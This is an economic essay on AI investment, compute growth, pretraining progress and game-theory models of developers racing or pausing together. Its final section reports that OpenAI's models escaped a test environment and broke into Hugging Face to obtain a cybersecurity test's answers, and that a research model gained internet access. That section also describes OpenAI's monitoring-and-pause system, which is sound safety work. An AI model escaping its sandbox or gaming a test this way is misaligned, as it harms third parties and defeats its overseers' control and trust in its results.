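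OpenAI's payments to Microsoft show why it matters whether the money comes from customers or investors. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. The figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI thus paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, so investors would have had to provide the rest even if all of its revenue had gone to Microsoft.

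Sometimes a company that invests in an AI developer is also its supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute and buy its models. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has bought anything. Its managers may see those sales as a reason to build another data centre. The arrangement amounts to an ordinary loan of capacity if the developer later finds customers, but otherwise the cloud company has paid for its own order.

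Anthropic's revenue now makes its own orders safer than this example suggests. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. But some of its customers may also depend on investors. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and in 2025 two customers provided almost a quarter. Reuters did not name those two. If they were AI start-ups, part of Anthropic's near-term demand would also depend on investors' expectations.

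Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That revenue reflected real demand, but it may not continue.

Orders that depend on investors' expectations are evidence for the explanation based on expected revenue. They could also shrink suddenly. If investors lost faith in one developer, several cloud companies could lose income at once.

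### What investors did in the autumn

On October 28 Alphabet reported that its revenue had risen 25% and its cloud revenue had doubled. Its shares then fell as much as 13%, which erased about $500 billion of market value. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) attributes the fall to capital expenditure of $51.4 billion in the quarter and free cash flow of minus $9 billion. Alphabet's revenue had also missed forecasts, so the spending may not have been the only cause.

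The two figures imply that Alphabet's business brought in about $42 billion in cash during the quarter. That would have covered all its capital expenditure a year or two earlier.

The doubling of cloud revenue is hard to explain only by Alphabet's rivalry with companies such as Microsoft, because customers rent servers for their own needs. But some of those customers are AI developers competing with each other. Anthropic is one of more than 100 significant Google Cloud customers that use Google's AI chips. The fall in Alphabet's share price shows that many investors doubted the spending would pay off, but it doesn't explain why Alphabet spends. Managers can disagree with shareholders for years, especially when the company earns large profits elsewhere.

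By October 26, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI servers, had fallen more than 30% that month as investors compared the cost of the build-out with its revenue. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI's flat revenue, CoreWeave fell another 12% and Nvidia fell 8%. The report explains only part of Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

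Yet investors wanted to put a great deal of new money into Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. On November 17, three weeks after Alphabet's results, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion. The sale raised $81 billion according to Landymore, and more than $100 billion according to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Dina. Reports also disagree on whether the shares have since gained or lost value.

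OpenAI had much more trouble raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. One investor in both companies said of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

OpenAI and Anthropic face the same rivals, and OpenAI has at least as much reason to fear falling behind. If fear of losing the race were enough to attract investment, OpenAI should not have found it so much harder than Anthropic to raise money. Investors preferred the company with more revenue and smaller losses, as we would expect if they were investing on the basis of expected revenue. They may have been backing the likely winner, as a supporter of the rivalry view could argue, but they would then be choosing that company because they expect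 customers to pay it.

### Unsold servers and falling rents

Earlier in the year, rising rents at CoreWeave and Oracle pointed to a shortage of compute, and in early November Subhani still found that demand exceeded supply.

The market for AI servers seems to have changed within weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", with servers accumulating and rents falling. Its report *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raises the question of whether developers committed to renting too many servers. Brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass capacity on to others.

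Rents for AI chips can fall even while demand grows. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If demand at a given price only triples in a year, it falls short of supply and rents drop. Rents on a particular chip also tend to fall as better ones arrive.

A new American rule may have added to the surplus. The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some data centres may have lost Chinese tenants and offered their servers to others. That part of the surplus would be due to legal limits on demand rather than customers' disappointment with the technology.

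Idle chips can be a sign of shortage. In October, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some sites were not ready and had no electricity for it. Chips without power add nothing to the supply that customers can rent, so if they were the main problem, rents should have risen. Unsold servers and falling rents together suggest that at least part of the market had more working capacity than customers wanted at the old price.

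Rivalry could explain the surplus, but an ordinary overestimate of future demand could explain it just as well. The start-ups renting out servers are better evidence, because a developer that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would use spare compute to train a better model. These start-ups either value the rent more than the extra research or badly need the cash, and in both cases money limits their part in the race. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim for small companies, but it is much weaker evidence about Alphabet, which has large profits from other products.

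### Whether the large companies cut their plans

Subhani writes that, as of November 2, the leading companies were not giving in to investors' demands for restraint, and calls the situation "a game of chicken nobody can quit". In chicken, each player would rather give way than crash, so a company that became certain its rival would never stop should stop. The two-firm game is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which investing is best whatever the rival does. If Subhani's comparison is right, the spending could end with one company dropping out while the others continue.

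OpenAI reduced the amount it wanted to raise, but its forecasts do not show a cut in planned spending. Around September 30, Anthropic began signing contracts for data centres that partners will run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Both companies made these decisions before the reports of unsold servers, so they are not evidence of how developers respond to a surplus.

A large company also might not react within weeks. Alphabet and Meta announced their 2026 budgets early in the year, so their 2027 budgets should be the first to reflect the autumn's news. Even then, a cloud company could reasonably keep building while rents fall if customers such as Anthropic have signed contracts they cannot cancel.

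## Whether more money makes AI progress faster

If the large AI companies cut their budgets in 2027, progress would probably slow, but by a smaller percentage than the budgets fell. A developer that doubles its spending doesn't make twice as many discoveries, and it may not be able to buy everything it needs.

### From money to better models

AI developers spend their research money mainly on compute and staff. Researchers use the compute to run experiments, such as training twenty small models on different mixtures of text and comparing the results. They then build the best ideas into a large model, which takes far more compute. More money pays for more experiments, but a team tries its most promising ideas first, so it usually learns less from the hundredth experiment than from the tenth. If every developer wants the same few experts, extra money may also raise those experts' pay without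 adding any researchers.

Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, and a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research compute progresses at a pace of 1.

| Research compute per year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 0.50 |
| $7 billion | 0.84 |
| $10 billion | 1.00 |
| $20 billion | 1.41 |
| $40 billion | 2.00 |

Quadrupling compute doubles the pace, because √4 = 2. Cutting compute by 30% lowers the pace by about 16%, because √0.7 is about 0.84. So if rivalry accounts for 30% of a developer's research compute, it accounts for only about 16% of its pace. Without a rival, company A in the household robot example would have had a 70% smaller budget, but its pace would have been only 45% slower.

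The answer depends on the assumption that the pace of AI progress follows the square root of compute. If it followed the fourth root instead, quadrupling compute would raise the pace by 41%, and cutting compute by 30% would lower the pace by 9%.

The table's figures also hold only if the price of compute stays the same. If all developers quadruple their budgets and drive up chip prices by 50%, each gets only 2.7 times as much compute, and its pace rises by 63% instead of doubling. The rest of the money goes to chipmakers.

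### How fast compute is growing

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. But growth in new capacity has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold per year since then. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

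When growth in chip sales slows, growth in total capacity slows more gradually. If companies sell chips with 10 units of capacity in the first year, then 60, 150 and 375 in the next three, total capacity goes from 10 to 70, 220 and 595. That is growth of 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true figures for many chips could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower than its estimates, and its count includes chips that are not yet running.

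Developers have increased the compute they use to train their largest models even faster, by about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The highest known figures have recently grown more slowly. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 940 septillion calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than twice its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released 14 months earlier. At 5 times a year, the figure would have grown more than sixfold in that time. But about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so someone may have trained a model with more compute.

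### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave the correct token a 50% chance in one place and 25% in another, its losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero.

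In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to the summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to giving each correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. The improvement looks small, but nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

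METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so a model that trained on more code could do better on it without improving as much at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 12 tokens with a loss of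 1.0 each. An equally good model that splits it into 10 longer tokens has the same total loss, 12, but an average of 1.2 per token. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-4o in 2024, which could make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it should, but would not explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards.

### Spending, methods or AI researchers

Extra spending during 2026 can't plausibly explain a sevenfold change by itself. Even if loss fell by the same amount every time training compute doubled, a developer whose compute used to double once a year would need seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase, to make loss fall seven times as fast. Standard formulas predict a slightly smaller drop from each successive doubling, so under them the developer would need even more compute. By comparison, the four biggest cloud companies plan to raise their capital expenditure by about 80% in 2026.

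Spending from earlier years could explain much more. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at pretraining than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. For at least part of that time, OpenAI was using its compute elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company had concentrated on later stages of training with a smaller model.

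A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), builds an explanation on this in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at about the same time. By then it also had far more compute than its earlier models had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

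If a developer's available compute doubles every year for three years but it keeps pretraining with the original amount, its loss hardly falls. When it then pretrains with all of it, it gets three doublings at once. An outsider sees progress accelerate sharply, although available compute has grown at a constant rate. In that case the money did speed up progress, but years after the company started spending it, and loss should stop falling so fast once no unused compute is left.

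Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute. But their largest models used roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so the gains at the frontier could be quite different.

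The effects of better methods and more money are also hard to separate, because some methods barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that can afford only small runs would have little reason to use this design and might never discover how much it helps large runs.

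The evidence that AI-assisted research caused the acceleration is weaker. Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, and OpenAI wrote in its post that many pretraining advances might come in rapid succession as soon as 2027. However, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that early results from an Epoch AI test suggest it can't yet. AI can speed up research without automating all of it, so it may well have contributed to the faster fall in loss, but a backlog of compute and human ideas could explain most of the fall without AI's help.

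Outsiders can't say much more without knowing how much compute OpenAI used for each model. Raschka notes that the company's chart shows loss by date and says he would like to see loss plotted against training compute.

### Progress that pretraining loss misses

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, so a developer can spend much more and get a much better model with the same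 pretraining loss.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability by April. On these three, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

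In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic adopted it later. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents, but OpenAI's similar acceleration came before agents were good enough to help much. Nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require a sudden increase in either company's total budget, though both needed enough compute for large-scale reinforcement learning.

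### When money stops being the limit

A rich developer can outbid others for chips, but this doesn't immediately increase the supply. If factories can supply 10 million chips this year and developers want 15 million, higher bids change who gets the chips and what they cost. Supply responds eventually. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and a larger share were powerful models.

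Customers also compete with researchers for compute. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, though by late November some developers had servers to spare. During a shortage, a developer with many new customers may have to move chips from research to serving them. Near-term demand then slows progress for a while, but it also brings in money for later research.

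The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and can do as much computing as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company with $70 billion but only 1.1 gigawatts could buy twice as many chips but run only half of them. The second $35 billion would not speed up its research until the company had built a power plant or got a larger grid connection, which can take years. Amazon's idle chips suggest that some companies have already reached this point.

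Export controls can stop a company from buying chips however much it can pay. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. Chinese developers have therefore rented American chips in data centres abroad, a practice the US rule of November 19 is meant to restrict.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the square-root rule held and release frequency accurately measured progress, a halved pace would mean Moonshot had lost three quarters of its research compute. But Moonshot might improve its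 models more with each release if it released less often.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already delayed its GLM-5.5 model, partly because of the chip shortage and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Z.AI can partly work around the shortage. It says a new design lets its latest model, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models about three to four times as large.

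### If compute grew more slowly

If discoveries keep getting harder, a 30% cut in one year is less serious than years of slower growth. Suppose the square-root rule still holds and a developer needs 3.3 times as much research compute each year just to keep its present pace.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Pace in the third year | Progress over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 100% | 3.0 years' worth |
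| 2.5-fold | 66% | 2.3 years' worth |
| 1.5-fold | 31% | 1.4 years' worth |
| None | 17% | 1.0 year's worth |

If discoveries did not get harder, the developer could stop adding compute and still make three years' worth of progress in three years. The truth is probably somewhere in between. In nostalgebraist's account, each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its one acceleration, even though compute was growing several-fold a year. This suggests that developers need much of the new compute just to keep up their pace. However, the scale for measuring ability is partly a matter of choice, and progress that looks like a straight line on this scale might be a curve on another.

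The table also leaves out AI-assisted research. If models do more of the research, a developer could choose better experiments and get more from the same chips, but would still need compute to run those experiments.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones were still better. They improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. About half of progress might therefore continue if only pretraining stopped improving. But the newer models may have used more compute in later stages of training, so a shortage of compute, which would affect those stages too, could slow progress more. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading American models, which aren't open-weight.

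### New work, repeated work and earlier releases

Even when rivalry leads companies to spend more, some of the extra money may not speed up progress, because companies may repeat each other's work. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of research compute. If they try entirely different ideas and learn from each other's results, their combined research is worth 200 units, and by the square-root rule they advance 41% faster than either would alone. If half of each developer's work repeats the other's, there are only 150 units of different work, and the gain is 22%. If they run the same experiments, the second developer adds nothing.

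Two laboratories can work on the same problem without wasting effort. If one can succeed where the other fails, having both makes the discovery come sooner on average, as in the patent races.

Rivals have good reason to keep their results secret, so they often have to repeat each other's work. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic spent part of 2025 scaling up a method that OpenAI had already mastered. Distillation avoids some of this repetition because the follower learns from the leader's model without redoing all the research behind it. When American companies block distillation, a developer like Z.AI has to spend more to reach the same point, and total research spending may rise without producing much new knowledge.

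Rivalry can also affect how soon the public sees progress. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every January, tests it for six months and releases it in July. One year, a rival's announcement leads the developer to cut testing to three months and release in April. That release comes only nine months after the previous one, so progress looks a third faster that year. If testing stays at three months, later releases will be 12 months apart again. The research has not sped up, although customers get each model three months sooner and rivals can start learning from it earlier.

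METR plots OpenAI's loss mostly by release date, so a few hurried releases in 2026 would have made the loss appear to fall faster than it did inside the company. They could account for only a small part of a sevenfold change. OpenAI also has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so its research is further ahead than its products. METR left that model out of its trend.

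## Whether racing developers could slow down together

A developer that cuts its safety tests short because of a rival's announcement might have preferred that both take longer. Many people in the AI industry see the whole race this way. They accept that the rivalry is real and that no developer can easily quit the race by itself, but they think rules that bind every developer could end the race.

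Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks that two chief executives made in January 2026. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men implied that they would develop AI more slowly without competitors, which is what the no-rival test is meant to determine. But the question was hypothetical, and neither man made a commitment.

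### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Treasury's reply

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The signers say the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

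The signers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to pause later. The signers say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any developer from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

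The statement fits the two-firm game, in which racing companies should welcome a limit that binds all of them. But the signers give a different reason, which is that they fear AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. A company with no rivals and excellent sales prospects might want extra time for the same reason.

A company can also support a future limit without giving anything up today. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Some critics suspect government limits would mainly protect established companies from newcomers.

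Others wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to build voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support, and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

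Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea on September 8. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". His argument assumes that China would not pause and that losing the race would be the worst possible outcome. If the second assumption is right, even a small chance that China would carry on is a reason to keep racing. But people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" think AI itself could cause a disaster as bad as losing to China. If they are right, the decision depends on how likely each disaster is.

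### Skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is an early formal model of this problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team chooses once how careful to be. A less careful team works faster but is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

A simplified version has two equally able teams. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If only one skimps on safety, it is sure to finish first but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so it has a 90% chance of winning safely and the careful team has no chance. If both skimp, each has a 45% chance of winning safely. Each team does better by skimping whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 50% chance they get when both are careful to the 45% they get when both skimp.

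A law that made both teams run the same tests would give them the better result. Amodei proposes something similar in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where outside experts would have to test the most powerful models and the government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would gain nothing by skipping those tests, but they could still train new models as fast as they liked.

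### When two racing companies would stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that watch each other and choose when to stop. Each company's technology advances by one step a year until the company stops for good. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk depends on how far the leading company has advanced.

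A company that continues increases its profit but risks losing all of it. If another year of progress would raise its profits by 10% and the hazard, meaning the chance of that loss, is 4% a year, it should continue. If the hazard is 12%, it should stop. In general, it should stop once the proportional gain in profit has fallen to the level of the hazard.

For example, let a company that has reached step *t*, with its rival at step *u*, have a market share of

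e^(0.2*t*) / (e^(0.2*t*) + e^(0.2*u*))

The market never grows, so a company can gain customers only by taking them from its rival. Its profits then grow at a yearly rate of 0.2 times the rival's market share. When the two companies are level, each has half the market, so profits grow by 10% a year. If the hazard is 0.01*t* a year, it is 1% at step 1 and 10% at step 10.

| Step reached | Hazard per year | Gain if the rival is level | Gain if the rival is still at step 0 |
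|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 5.2 | 5.2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 8% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 12% | 10% | 1.7% |

A company whose rival had stayed at step 0 would stop at about step 5.2, because by then it would have 74% of the market and too little left to win. Two companies at the same step may go as far as step 10. Neither goes further, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see it, find that the gain from continuing no longer exceeds the hazard, and stop too.

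Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading company always stops somewhere between these two points if both companies are rational and see each other's decisions immediately. The exact point depends on which company stops first. If A stopped at step 5, B would continue to about 7.5 and take 62% of the market, which gives A a reason to keep going. The chance of a disaster along the way is about 13% if the leader stops at 5.2 and 39% if it stops at 10.

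With a binding agreement, the companies would stop at step 0. They would split the market equally either way, so advancing together would add danger but no profit. Rivalry accounts for all of the progress in this example because the market is fixed.

The result changes if each step also raises a company's revenue by 5%. Two companies bound by an agreement would then advance until the hazard reached 5%, at step 5. In a race, each would gain 15% a year when the two were level, so they might continue to step 15. Expected demand explains the first five steps, and rivalry explains up to ten more. Those extra steps would raise the chance of a disaster from 12% to as much as 68%.

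### Slow news and distrust

A company that stops development depends on its rival to notice and stop as well. If the rival is slow to find out, the company loses customers while the danger continues. If the rival never stops, the company loses those customers without ending the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that both companies would want to stop immediately if they trusted each other. If they kept racing, disaster would occur after an average of one year. The values below, measured in years of the company's current profit, follow from their formulas when news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive.

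| What company A does | B is willing to stop | B will never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever, as B does | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stops first and waits for B to notice | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Stops on an agreed date, as B does if willing | 10 | 0.7 |
| Lets that date pass until it sees that B has stopped | 5.5 | 1.2 |

If A thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that B is willing to stop, stopping is never worth the risk. Both companies then race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first, and they may also race forever. Above 17%, A does better by stopping first than by racing forever, so endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is willing to stop, two willing companies race forever at most about 4% of the time.

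The companies need little trust in each other because the danger is so great. But even companies that trust each other completely can end up racing forever if news travels very slowly. In this example, that becomes possible when the average delay exceeds 15 years. If the danger were about half as great, the threshold would be six years.

Faster news has mixed effects. If the average delay falls from two years to 15 months, A needs less trust to stop first, about 13% instead of 17%. But A needs more trust to keep to an agreed date, about 11% instead of 9%, because A now loses less by waiting to see whether B has stopped. Two companies with 10% trust could therefore stop together with an average delay of two years but not with one of 15 months.

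Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could be harmful for a different reason. In their model, the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Each team chooses only once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint, so the information only helps it judge how much risk to take to win.

### Pacing instead of stopping

Few people in the industry propose the drastic step of stopping permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can slow down and speed up again. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. Disaster is a risk only when the leading company is ahead of safety research, and companies that are pacing advance no faster than that research.

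Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. Suppose also that safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research.

| Hazard per year | What the companies can do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace |
| Above 10% | Pace, because always racing is no longer stable |

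The lower limit is the profit growth the two companies give up when both pace themselves. When both race, each company's profits grow by 10% a year, because its own progress adds 20% and its rival's progress takes away 10%. Pacing at half speed gives up half of that growth, or 5% a year. If the hazard is below this limit, both companies earn more by racing and neither wants a common rule. The public might still want one, since the companies count only their own lost profits.

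The upper limit of 10% is half of the 20% a company earns from its own progress, which it gives up if it slows down alone. Between the limits, both companies would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A common rule is most useful in this range because it could change what each company expects the other to do, even if their preferences stay the same.

If safety research moved at three quarters of top speed, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Companies would give up less speed to stay safe, so they could slow down together at lower levels of danger.

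The outcome also depends on how much companies can hide. They often have better models internally than they sell, as OpenAI does. If a rival's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, a company can build a secret lead while pretending to pace. In the example, with a discount rate of 15% a year and a hazard of 7%, pacing can last only if models stay hidden for less than about 4.7 years, or about one year if the hazard is 5.5%. Real delays are probably shorter than that, but the other numbers are guesses.

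Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the companies know the hazard and agree on it, but researchers disagree widely about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while many others think it is tiny. A company that believes the hazard is 2% a year will race even if its rival believes it is 12%, and to that rival it will look just like a company that never stops.

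### One developer's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might slow AI development. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer would ruin all three.

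| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule for the developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the period by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The thresholds differ mainly because a developer that delays alone improves its rivals' chances at the prize, while all three developers' chances stay the same if they delay together.

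One developer slowing down alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan assigns a third of the danger to each developer, so the other two still cause most of it. If they did not slow down at all, the first developer's cut would still lower the risk to about 61%, so its influence on them accounts for only about four percentage points of the improvement.

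These figures rest on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce this. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to make developers move this fast, but it can't show that rivalry does so.

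The results change considerably with other inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If developers learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule would not slow them down, because delay would only prolong the danger. The model also leaves out foreign competitors and customer revenue during the period, so it can't be used to compare rivalry with near-term demand.

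Gan finds that the race in the model would also end if every developer published its discoveries immediately, because no one could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real developers would be tempted to keep their best ideas secret, and even a short delay in publishing would restore some of the advantage of being first.

### OpenAI's two pauses

While these models were appearing, OpenAI stopped some of its work on its own. In July 2026, it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. On August 18, it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI was preparing for release, and that the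 company also put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and the company said it would not pass this cost on to customers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

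OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

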